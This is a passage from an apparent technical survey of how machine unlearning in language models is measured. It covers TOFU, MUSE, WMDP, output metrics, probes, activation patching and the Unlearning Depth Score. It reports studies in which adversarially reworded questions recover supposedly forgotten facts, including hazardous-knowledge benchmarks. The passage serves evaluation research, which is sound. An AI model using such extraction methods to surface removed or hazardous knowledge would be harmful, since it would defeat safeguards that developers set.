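Wu and colleagues' projections also work without locating where the knowledge is stored. In repeated runs, they placed the projections after randomly chosen layers. After four subjects had been unlearned, the combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.890 with one projected layer and 0.905 with two. Random placement should often have failed if the method depended on finding the layers that held biology or physics. The number of directions mattered much more, since using one direction per subject instead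 of two lowered the score to 0.591. The projection seems to block a route that the answers take through many layers.

There is a similar explanation for why RMU works best in early layers. Dang and colleagues found that it works less well in middle and later layers, but that an adaptive version, which scales the push to the size of each hidden state, works in most of them. The original may have worked less well in later layers because its push was too weak, whether or not the facts were stored there.

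Overlap between topics is another difficulty. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that different kinds of knowledge share the same directions, and criticises existing methods for pushing activations regardless of which features they contain. Anyone pruning weights or resetting whole layers must also choose what to spare.

Knowledge may also be stored in parts of a model that a method doesn't edit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that attention, which PISCES leaves unchanged, seems to store some of it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* proposes editing the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. RMU, PISCES and the projections from Wu and colleagues don't change those vectors, so later training can still use anything the model has stored there about a name.

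## Tests of what the model says

In most papers, researchers test an unlearning method by asking the unlearned model about the forget set and scoring either the answers it writes or the probabilities it gives to prepared answers. The simplest score is forget accuracy, the share of these questions that the model still gets right. For free-text answers, many researchers instead use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

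A model that never saw the material can still score above zero, as the reference models for MUSE did. Before any training on the invented authors in *TOFU*, Llama 2 7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 out of 1 on questions about them. Training raised the score to 0.98.

### Three standard benchmarks

TOFU tests unlearning on 200 fictitious authors, so researchers know exactly where a model learned about them. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each one. In an early trial, GPT-4 also chose the biographical details. It gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers", which another model might have guessed. The final version sets details such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

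Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all 4,000 TOFU questions and another without the forget set, which covers 2, 10 or 20 authors. The second copy is the retrained reference, and making it takes little compute because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. Utility also includes questions outside this material. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) counts 100 about real authors and 117 about world facts. TOFU can show whether a method makes a model resemble one that never learned a few isolated biographies. It is less informative about knowledge from a model's original training, where the same fact may have appeared in many texts.

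MUSE uses real text, namely the Harry Potter novels and BBC news articles published after the base model's release. It tests a model against six criteria. Three reflect what the data's owner wants, which is a model that doesn't reproduce the text, can't answer questions about it and doesn't reveal that it was in the training data. The other three reflect what the company running the model wants, which is for the model to stay useful, even when the forget set is large and after repeated unlearning requests. MUSE measures copying and privacy separately, which TOFU's original scores do not.

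WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, has no retrained reference model for comparison. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on it, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Publishing truly dangerous information would have helped attackers, so the questions cover related knowledge, such as its precursors or components. The WMDP paper describes 4,157 questions, but *TULIP* gives 3,668 for the benchmark: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry.

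Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. Inferring a lack of knowledge from a low score is reasonable for an ordinary model. The inference is weaker after a method like RMU, which disrupts the model's processing of these topics, because a score near the guessing level of 25 percent then fits lost knowledge and blocked knowledge equally well.

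### The truth ratio and forget quality

Fine-tuning makes the exact wording of an answer especially likely, so a model might stop using that wording and still favour the fact. TOFU's truth ratio therefore uses a rephrased version of the correct answer, a, and compares it with five false answers of the same form. One of the false answers, for example, gives Carmen Montenegro's genre as romance instead of historical fiction. If |a| is the number of tokens in an answer, then

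R = average of p(false answer)^(1/|false answer|) / p(a)^(1/|a|)

The exponents turn each probability into an average per token, so that answers don't score lower just for being longer. Suppose the original model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 per token and the false ones 0.2 on average. Then R is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If unlearning changes these numbers to 0.5 and 0.45, R rises to 0.9, because the correct answer is now only slightly more probable per token than the false ones.

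Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained reference, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test finds the share of questions with a ratio at or below it in each model. D is the largest difference between the two shares. For n questions, the formula in *TOFU* gives a p-value of

p = 2e^(−nD²)

If D is 0.2, the shares differ by 20 percentage points at their widest gap. Forget quality is then 0.40 with the 40 questions about two authors, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, but 0.0000002 with the 400 questions about 20 authors. A high score on the smallest forget set is therefore weak evidence, because a test with so few questions can miss a considerable difference. A forget quality of 0.99 also does not mean that the model has forgotten 99% of the knowledge.

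The test separates clear cases. On the 400 questions, a model that had learned about all the authors differed from the reference with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. When *TOFU* compared reference models trained on different amounts of retained data, the p-values on forgotten questions were between 0.77 and 0.99. For a series of deletion requests, *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) calculates forget quality over all the requests together, so the score falls if an early deletion is later reversed.

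### Extraction strength and membership inference

Extraction strength measures how much of a correct answer an evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If the shortest sufficient opening contains k of the answer's T tokens, the score is 1 − k/T. For example, the answer about Carmen Montenegro has ten words and ends in "Historical Fiction". If each word counts as one token, a model that can finish the answer after three words scores 0.7. A model that has no information about her genre may need the first nine words, but it can still score 0.1 by predicting "Fiction" after "Historical". For a related measure, exact memorization, the evaluator supplies all the correct preceding tokens at each position and counts how often the model's top prediction is the correct next token.

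Membership inference addresses privacy. In MUSE, the evaluator measures how unfamiliar each text is to the model, based on the probabilities of its tokens. The AUC is the probability that a random forgotten article looks less familiar than a random article the model never trained on. It is near 0 for the original model, which recognises the forgotten articles, and should be about 0.5 after successful unlearning. Lee and colleagues compare it with the value for the retrained reference:

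Privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference) / AUC of reference

The reference had an AUC of 0.47 on the news articles. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.98 would therefore have a leakage of about +109 percent, because it would predict the articles it was meant to forget less well than articles it had never seen. A large negative value means it still predicts them better than unseen articles. The table gives some of the MUSE results for news.

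| Model | Word-for-word copying | Questions on forget set | Privacy leakage (%) | Questions on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Ascent with KL term | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO with retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

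Gradient difference almost matches the reference on questions about the forget set, but its privacy leakage is as bad as the original model's, but in the opposite direction. *GROM* (2026) reported a leakage of only −3.8 on the same news articles for a method that needs no iterative fine-tuning. A single leakage figure should be read with some caution because *EvoMU* (2026) notes that the underlying measure can vary a lot between random samples of text.

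### Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers score unlearning in many ways, so they can disagree about whether a method worked because they measured different things. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) combined TOFU, MUSE and WMDP in one software package and used it to test twelve metrics on models whose training they knew.

They first tested faithfulness, which is how well a metric distinguishes models that have the target knowledge from models that don't. They trained 30 small language models on material that included the facts about 20 TOFU authors, in forms such as biographies and reworded questions, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it scores a random model from the first group higher than a random model from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

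Robustness measures how a metric's score changes after someone modifies an unlearned model. Storing the weights with less precision can't restore knowledge, so a metric loses points if it then detects more knowledge than before. Dorna and colleagues also briefly trained the unlearned model and the retrained reference on the forget set. If the score rises by 0.4 for the unlearned model and by 0.1 for the reference, the metric is rated only 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because it had missed something in the unlearned model that made relearning easy. They used about 400 unlearned models for these tests, excluding any that had lost more than a fifth of their utility or that the metric did not count as unlearned.

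| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The truth ratio here is the probability of the correct answer divided by the sum of the probabilities of the correct and false answers, a variant that rises with knowledge. It was the most faithful metric but not a robust one. None of the 60 models in the faithfulness test had learned about the authors and then gone through unlearning. A metric can therefore be very good at distinguishing models that learned the information from models that never did, and still fail to detect knowledge that an unlearning method has suppressed.

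Extraction strength did best overall. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) used a stricter robustness formula, under which extraction strength kept its high score but the truth ratio's overall score fell to 0.54. Membership inference also has the practical drawback of needing unseen text of the same kind as the forget set, and often a reference model. Dorna and colleagues could generate more invented authors for this purpose, but a company with a finished model usually has neither the text nor a reference model.

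### Near-perfect scores and leaked answers

In 2026, researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft compared these scores with what a model reveals under pressure. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU and applied six unlearning methods to it. Microsoft Research presented the results in November in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

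Two of the methods don't change the model's weights. SPUL puts a few trained vectors in front of every question, and ICUL adds examples to the prompt, including a wrong answer to the question to be forgotten. Both scored poorly on forget quality with larger forget sets, so Gupta and colleagues tested only the other four methods for leaks. A second language model wrote adversarial versions of the 40 questions about two forgotten authors and revised those that failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

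| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Leaks, 2 authors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not tested |

After unlearning, adversarial questions produced leaks in 72.8 to 84.3 percent of replies, compared with 87.5 percent for the model without unlearning. Even fairly direct wordings produced leaks in at least 77.5 percent of replies.

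Some of these leaks are unmistakable. One model repeated, almost word for word, the training answer that a supposedly forgotten author had won the Prix Goncourt. But the percentages are less certain than they look, because a person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. The judge had given a score of 0.74 to a reply that named the wrong occupation for both of an author's parents, and only 0.19 to one that revealed the right answer.

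The study also reports no leak rate for a model that was not trained on the authors, and such a model could guess some answers. In the paper's main example, the reply after SimNPO unlearning gives Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, which his surname already suggests. If guessing alone produced leaks in 20 percent of replies, NPO, which lowered the leak rate from 87.5 to 72.8 percent, would have removed about a fifth of the leaks that depend on training. If guessing produced leaks in 70 percent of replies, NPO would have removed most of them. The study therefore shows that a model can still leak answers when its forget quality is near-perfect, but not how much of the knowledge survived.

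By contrast, when Gupta and colleagues asked the four models plain versions of the questions translated into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95 percent) counted as leaks. The rate was 10 percent in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This is evidence that unlearning in English does not generally leave the same facts exposed in other languages.

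The comparison with English isn't direct, however, because these questions were not adversarial and the test used ROUGE-L instead of the judge. If the correct answers were in English, a reply in another script would share few words with them even if it gave the same information. The original model may also have been unable to recall the authors in other languages, since it had learned about them only in English.

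### When nonsense passes for forgetting

Tests of outputs can also give a high score to a model that no longer works. *TOFU* warns that a model producing random words gives true and false answers similarly tiny probabilities. Its truth ratios may then match those of the retrained reference, which also has no basis for favoring true answers, and this match would give it a high forget quality.

Gradient ascent did well at forgetting the news articles in MUSE. It had the lowest possible scores for copying and for questions about the forget set, and its privacy leakage was the closest to zero of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested. But it also scored zero on the retain set. Gradient difference far overshot its target in Dorna and colleagues' comparison on TOFU, scoring 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting, while the retrained reference scored only 0.31.

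The usual remedy is to report utility alongside forgetting. In TOFU, utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores: probability, ROUGE and truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. A harmonic mean is low if any one score is close to zero, so good results on world facts can't compensate for a collapse on the retained authors. Utility can therefore reveal a model that produces nonsense everywhere, but not one that does so only on forgotten topics. NPO did this in the comparison by Mekala and colleagues, where its utility was normal but few of its replies on those topics were sensible.

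Dorna and colleagues therefore also check whether replies to forgotten questions are fluent. When they combined scores for forgetting, privacy and utility, SimNPO ranked first with 0.53 and RMU second with 0.52, compared with 0.58 for the reference. They caution that combining the same scores differently can produce very different rankings.

### Recognising an unlearned model

Unlearning may be detectable even when a model's replies reveal none of the forgotten answers. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that unlearning leaves persistent "fingerprints" in both a language model's behaviour and its internal representations. They used supervised classification, training a classifier on labelled examples to tell unlearned models from others. They found that the traces are detectable in a model's replies even when the prompts are unrelated to the forgotten material.

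Such a trace is not evidence that the forgotten information is still there, because a method could erase a fact completely and still change the model's style recognisably. But a retrained reference would have no such trace, because it never went through unlearning, so a model that an observer can reliably tell apart from it does not meet the (ε, δ) definition for small ε and δ. A score based only on the forget set can miss this difference, because it also appears in answers about other subjects.

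The trace matters more if it also shows what the developer removed. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, warn that an observer may be able to infer which targets a developer unlearned, even if no question can retrieve them. This could expose sensitive training data or a developer's internal policies. If a patient had asked a hospital to delete a record, an observer could learn that the record had been in the training data, even if the model no longer disclosed its contents.

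## Tests that look inside the network

A model's replies can't settle whether it still stores an answer after unlearning, so evaluators also examine the network's internals. They look for residual knowledge in the model's activations, compare its weights before and after unlearning, or copy activations from one model into another and see how the answer changes. Unlike a plain question, these tests carry the risk that the evaluator's tool may itself supply the information it appears to find.

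### Reading a hidden state

Evaluators train probes on a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. Li and colleagues used linear probes on a model unlearned with RMU and found little hazardous knowledge in its hidden states.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a more powerful probe that writes whole answers. For each layer, they copied the unlearned model's final readout, the part that turns a hidden state into a score for every token. They trained this copy on 80 percent of the questions and answers in the forget set and tested it on the rest. When asked about the news articles in MUSE, a model unlearned with NPO said that Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish in 2004, but the probe three layers before the end gave the right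 year, 2005. On the biology questions in WMDP, the model unlearned with RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2 percent, compared with 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO. Yet the probe recovered substantially more from the RMU model's hidden states than from those of the other two.

The linear probes may have missed knowledge that a better probe could decode, or the better probe may have learned some of the answers during its own training. For LLaMA2-7B, the copied readout has about 131 million adjustable weights (32,000 tokens times 4,096 numbers in the hidden state). Only 20 of the 100 questions about the news articles were left for the test. On TOFU, the training questions probably covered the same 20 authors as the test questions, so learning an author's birthplace could help the probe answer a question about his language. Training the same probe on a retrained reference would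 have shown how much the probe contributes, but Reisizadeh and colleagues did not do this.

The logit lens avoids this problem because it applies the model's own final readout to earlier hidden states and needs no training. But that readout was trained to work on the last hidden state, and unlearning can change how earlier layers represent a fact. Suppose the readout scores the year 1948 by the first number in the hidden state. If unlearning moves that signal to the second number in a middle layer, the logit lens will miss it, even though later layers may still be able to use it.

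Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models without decoding any answer. The evaluator runs the same texts through both and records their hidden states at one layer in two tables, X and Y, with one row per text. After shifting each column so that its average is zero, the evaluator computes

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if both models place the same texts close together and the same texts far apart, even if one model's hidden states are a rotated copy of the other's. It is 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. Xu and colleagues use CKA, among other measures, to study whether unlearning can be reversed.

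A difference in CKA can reflect the traces of unlearning that Chen and colleagues found in intermediate activations, rather than the forgotten knowledge. Two models can also have a CKA close to 1 when only one of them contains a particular date, because a single date affects very little of the overall pattern.

### Swapping parts between two models

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state can change a model's answer. The evaluator runs one model on a question, saves some of its activations, and inserts them into a second model as it processes the same question. If the second model's answer changes, the inserted activations caused the change. Kim and colleagues used this method when they transplanted a hidden state into their reference model.

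Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used patching to find out which parts of a model produce the apparent forgetting. For each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, they chose ten familiar concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. They unlearned these with gradient difference and DPO, using passages from the models' original training data or a replica of it. Then, in each test, they restored one kind of component in five neighbouring layers.

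One kind was the neurons' output vectors, which they call value vectors. These are weights, so restoring them means copying the old weights back. Another was the neurons' coefficients, the numbers that determine how strongly each value vector is added to the hidden state. Coefficients are activations, so the researchers took them from the original model as it processed the same question. They treated the output of the attention parts in the same way. They measured success with a recovery score,

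score = 1 − E_restored / E_unlearned

where E is the mean squared difference between a model's token scores and the original model's. If restoring a component reduces this difference from 10 to 2, the score is 0.8.

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers gave scores of 0.8 or more. Restoring attention gave scores above 0.3, mostly through its effect on later coefficients. When the researchers held those coefficients fixed, restoring attention gave at most about 0.08 on LLaMA and 0.2 on OLMo. They concluded that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and changes how the model retrieves it.

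The result for value vectors is weaker evidence than it looks. In the toy network with a gate, the output for a fact is g·v. If unlearning has set g to 0, restoring v changes nothing, whether or not v had been erased. Restoring g is more informative, because the answer returns only if v survived. The gate is a single number that is the same for every fact, so it can't select an answer. But LLaMA2-7B has 11,008 coefficients in each layer, and the researchers recorded them from a model that was giving the right answer. The last layers of the unlearned model can evidently still produce the old answers, but the original model's coefficients may have selected them.

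Comparing the weights directly avoids this problem. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched the same two models for value vectors that clearly belong to one concept. LLaMA2-7B has 352,256 value vectors. For each candidate, they computed which tokens it makes most likely, had GPT-4 rate how clearly those tokens pointed to a single topic, and checked the highest-rated ones by hand. One vector in LLaMA's layer 20, for example, favours "Harry", "Hog", "Row" and "wand". They kept a vector only if adding random noise to it damaged answers about its concept much more than other answers. This left 285 concept vectors.

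The table shows results for LLaMA. Cosine similarity compares the direction of a concept vector before and after unlearning, and 1 means no change. The last two columns measure how closely the model's answers match the wording of its earlier answers, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Answers about the concept | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.999 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
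| DPO | 0.999 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.999 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Noise added to the concept vector | 0.194 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

The fine-tuning methods changed the answers drastically but moved the concept vectors about a thousand times less than the noise did. They had a larger effect on how strongly the model activated those vectors. For ten concepts, the average activation on ordinary questions was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Most of the adversarial prompts that Hong and colleagues (2025) tried raised the activation about as much in the original model as in the unlearned ones.

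A fall from 2.50 to 2.14 is only 14 percent. That is probably too little to explain such a large change in the answers, so other parts of the model must have contributed, perhaps including the inhibiting neurons that Yang and colleagues found in *Erase or Hide?*. The concept vectors also hold only part of what the model knows about a concept, since adding noise to one of them left about half of the wording of the answers intact. Hong and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that unlearning may have erased knowledge in places they did not examine, such as the attention layers. But the evidence of suppression is strong for the vectors they did examine, because the comparison doesn't depend on activations taken from the original model.

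### The Unlearning Depth Score

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee and colleagues used patching to create a score for comparing unlearning methods. The Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) is calculated from the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained reference model. It runs from 0, when the knowledge is intact, to 1, when it is as absent as in the reference model.

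The evaluator gives the models a question together with the beginning of the correct answer, up to the words that state the fact. In the first stage, the evaluator takes the reference's hidden state at layer ℓ, at the positions where the model predicts those words, and inserts it into the original model. If the fact has T tokens, the average fall in their log-probability is

Δ_ref(ℓ) = (1/T) · Σ [log p₀(yₜ) − log p_patched(yₜ)]

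where p₀ is the original model's probability for token yₜ and p_patched is its probability after the swap. A large fall means that the original's hidden state at that layer carries something about the fact that the reference's does not. The evaluator repeats this for each layer and ignores layers where the fall is 0.05 or less.

The second stage is the same, except that the hidden state comes from the unlearned model. Call the resulting fall Δ_unl(ℓ). The layer erasure ratio is

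r(ℓ) = Δ_unl(ℓ) / Δ_ref(ℓ), limited to the range from 0 to 1

If the unlearned model's hidden state does as much damage as the reference's, the ratio is 1 and the layer counts as erased. If it does no damage, the ratio is 0. The score for one fact is an average of these ratios in which layers with more of the knowledge count for more:

UDS = Σ Δ_ref(ℓ) · r(ℓ) / Σ Δ_ref(ℓ)

The model's score is the average over all the facts in the forget set. To check the score, Lee and colleagues applied it to models that had been trained on only some of the 20 authors in the forget set. For 1-billion-parameter Llama models, the score was 0.153 when a tenth of these authors were left out of training and 0.496 when half were left out, so it roughly follows the missing share.

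### One fact, two verdicts

Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference between UDS and the logit lens with a model trained by DPO to prefer "I don't know", using the fact that an author's genre is historical fiction. For the logit lens, they decode each model's hidden state with the original model's final readout, then calculate the falls in log-probability, the ratios and the average as for UDS. The table shows every other layer.

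| Layer | Reference: patching | Reference: lens | Unlearned: patching | Unlearned: lens | Ratio: patching | Ratio: lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ignored | 0.375 | ignored | 0.250 | ignored | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.053 | 0.312 | −0.059 | 0.812 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 1.375 | 0.039 | 1.375 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 1.250 | 0.088 | 2.062 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.926 | 0.299 | 2.465 | 0.23 | 1 |
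| 15 | 1.713 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For patching, the reference's falls in these layers add up to 4.249. Multiplying each fall by its ratio and adding the results gives 0.862, so the score is 0.862/4.249, or about 0.20. The same calculation for the logit lens gives about 0.76. With all the layers included, UDS is 0.209 and the logit lens score is 0.801. The fact therefore appears mostly intact under patching and mostly erased under the logit lens.

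The two methods disagree most in the middle layers. At layer 13, the final readout decodes less about the genre from the unlearned model's hidden state than from the reference's, although the reference never learned the genre. But when the original model's last layers process the unlearned model's hidden state, the average probability per token falls only to 74 percent of its original value, compared with 27 percent for the reference's hidden state. The last layers can evidently use a signal that the readout alone can't decode. At layer 15, the two methods agree exactly because no layers remain, so patching also just applies the original model's readout.

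That last row also suggests that this knowledge isn't hidden very deeply. At layer 15, the average probability per token is still 65 percent of the original model's. The unlearned model might therefore produce the genre if given the start of the sentence, even though it outputs "I don't know" when asked directly. A test of answer probabilities could have detected this without looking inside the network.

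Patching can also credit the unlearned model with information that comes from the original model, although the first stage partly controls for this. The evaluator replaces the hidden state only where the model predicts the fact, so the original model keeps its own hidden states at the other positions and can retrieve the fact from them in later layers. It can do the same when the inserted state comes from the reference, so a smaller fall for the unlearned model does reveal a difference between the two. But the reference may have been about to give a wrong genre, and its hidden state could push the original towards that mistake. An unlearned model's hidden state that favoured no genre would do less damage, and the score alone can't distinguish it from one that contains the right genre.

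A high score can mislead in the other direction, because UDS measures activations, not weights. The toy network whose gate comes before the stored values would get a high score even though those values remain intact. Because the ratio is capped at 1, a model with badly scrambled hidden states also gets the same score as a perfect one.

The score can vary widely between kinds of facts within one model. For a model trained directly on "I don't know" answers, Lee and colleagues found a score of 0.624 on 21 yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions. They suggest the difference arises because "I don't know" acts as a denial of a yes-or-no answer but has no connection with the content of a title or a name.

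### Twenty metrics on the same models

Lee and colleagues tested whether UDS is better than existing measures by comparing 20 metrics using the approach from *OpenUnlearning*. They used 60 models to test faithfulness and 150 unlearned models from eight methods to test robustness. Their stricter robustness formula also lowers a metric's score if the metric detects less knowledge after the weights are rounded to 4 bits, or if relearning increases the detected knowledge less in the unlearned model than in the reference model.

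| Metric | Faithfulness | Stability after rounding | Stability after relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.716 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

UDS came first overall, but two other metrics that use internal measurements, CKA and Fisher information, were less faithful than extraction strength, which uses only the model's outputs. Of all 20 metrics, CKA was the most stable after rounding, yet it barely distinguished models that knew the authors from models that did not, so stability does not show that a metric detects knowledge.

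As in the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, none of the 60 models in the faithfulness test had been through unlearning, so the 0.971 doesn't show that UDS detects suppressed knowledge. Each metric's robustness was tested only on models that the metric classified as unlearned, so the robustness scores for different metrics come from different models. All the models were 1-billion-parameter Llama models trained on TOFU, whose answers are short facts. Dangerous knowledge that takes several steps of reasoning would be harder to reduce to a few tokens.

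UDS normally requires a retrained reference, but Lee and colleagues found that the second stage alone ranks the 150 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.994. The second stage alone can therefore show which of two methods went deeper, but it has no fixed value that marks complete removal. With the reference, a cutoff of 0.77 best separated the 30 models that had learned the authors from the 30 that had not. For each of the eight unlearning methods, the researchers picked the version with the best combination of forgetting, privacy and utility. Only two of the eight scored above the cutoff, AltPO with 0.816 and a method called UNDIAL with 0.871. UNDIAL did very badly on membership inference.

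### A second internal measure

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, provide an outside check on UDS with a measure called J-Access. It uses a modified logit lens, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the remaining layers would transform a hidden state before decoding it. If h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and h_T is a later one, the lens first computes

J = average of ∂h_T / ∂h_ℓ over ordinary text

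This table shows how much each number in the later state changes when a number in the earlier one changes slightly. The lens multiplies h_ℓ by J and then applies the readout. This is only a linear approximation of the later layers, but it can account for some of the shifts that cause errors in the ordinary logit lens.

The researchers asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without naming him. They kept only the cases where the model didn't give the name and checked whether part of it appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the middle or later layers. They scaled the results so that the original model scores 1 and the retrained reference scores 0. The name was more accessible in 85 percent of 398 unlearned TOFU models than in the reference, and the median score was 0.69. The median varied greatly by unlearning method and was 0.00 for NPO but 1.00 for direct training on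 "I don't know".

J-Access and UDS agreed fairly well. Models with more access to the name tended to have a lower UDS (correlation −0.72). Since one measure decodes tokens and the other swaps hidden states, they are unlikely to share all the same errors.

Song and colleagues also trained some of the models on facts about some forgotten authors and then tested them on other forgotten authors. In models unlearned with gradient difference, forgotten answers returned at a rate of 0.025 when UDS was 0.97 and 0.800 when it was 0.34. For RMU, the rate was zero at a UDS of 0.99 and 0.695 at 0.17. This supports UDS more directly than the faithfulness test does, because these models had been through unlearning.

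J-Access itself was a weaker predictor. Its correlation with the return of forgotten answers was 0.35 overall and only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual output test, the models an auditor would most need to judge. It was no better than chance at predicting which facts would return.

When Song and colleagues added a penalty on J-Access to the unlearning loss, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned rose from 0.283 to 0.387. UDS hardly changed. The penalty apparently made the names harder to detect with the lens without removing the knowledge behind them. The size of the increase in returned answers is uncertain because there were only three runs per setting. Still, a developer who trains against an internal test needs a different test to check the result.

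### Restoring features in image classifiers

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and colleagues tried to bring back a forgotten class in image classifiers. They took a network trained on a very large image collection and fine-tuned it on one of two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 or ImageNette. They then applied 12 methods to make it forget birds from CIFAR-10 or gas pumps from ImageNette. With a sparse autoencoder, they split the activations of a middle or later layer into features and chose those most specific to each forgotten class, 20 for birds and 40 for gas pumps. Switching off the bird features in the original network lowered its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and barely affected the other classes.

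They then showed each picture to both the original and the unlearned network. For every chosen feature j, they replaced the unlearned network's value with

ĥ(j) = h_unl(j) + α · [h_orig(j) − h_unl(j)]

and let the remaining layers finish the classification. The table shows the percentage of pictures of the forgotten class that the network classified correctly. EU-k resets some of the network's layers and trains them again.

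| Method | Birds: before | Birds: layer 8 | Birds: layer 10 | Gas pumps: before | Gas pumps: layer 8 | Gas pumps: layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0 | 95.7 | 99.4 | 0 | 43.4 | 99.0 |
| Random labels | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 4.3 | 99.8 |
| SalUn | 0 | 63.3 | 96.3 | 0 | 33.2 | 100 |
| L1-Sparse | 0 | 97.6 | 99.4 | 0 | 84.7 | 96.9 |
| SSD | 1.3 | 2.2 | 48.3 | 0 | 13.6 | 38.6 |
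| EU-k | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On each dataset, five of the 12 methods went from 0 to more than 90 percent in at least one layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class, but that EU-k deletes it.

The equation makes that conclusion doubtful. With α = 1, it would set the feature to its value in the original network. But the researchers used α = 10, so if a feature is 1 in the original network and 0.2 in the unlearned one, its new value is 0.2 + 10 · 0.8 = 8.2. The test therefore takes the features by which the original network recognised a bird, makes them several times stronger, and passes them to the unlearned network. A correct answer shows that the remaining layers choose "bird" when given this signal, but not that the unlearned network could still produce the signal from the picture.

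The retrained network is the best evidence for this objection. It was given no pictures labelled as birds during fine-tuning, yet it reached 99.4 percent. Jang and colleagues attribute this to bird features from the earlier training. That training plausibly taught the network what birds look like, but it would not have taught it which of its ten new outputs stood for "bird". If the final layer started from random weights, as is usual, that link may have come from the test. During retraining, the network learned not to choose the bird output for the nine other classes. A strong signal unlike any of those classes could then lead to the bird output by elimination.

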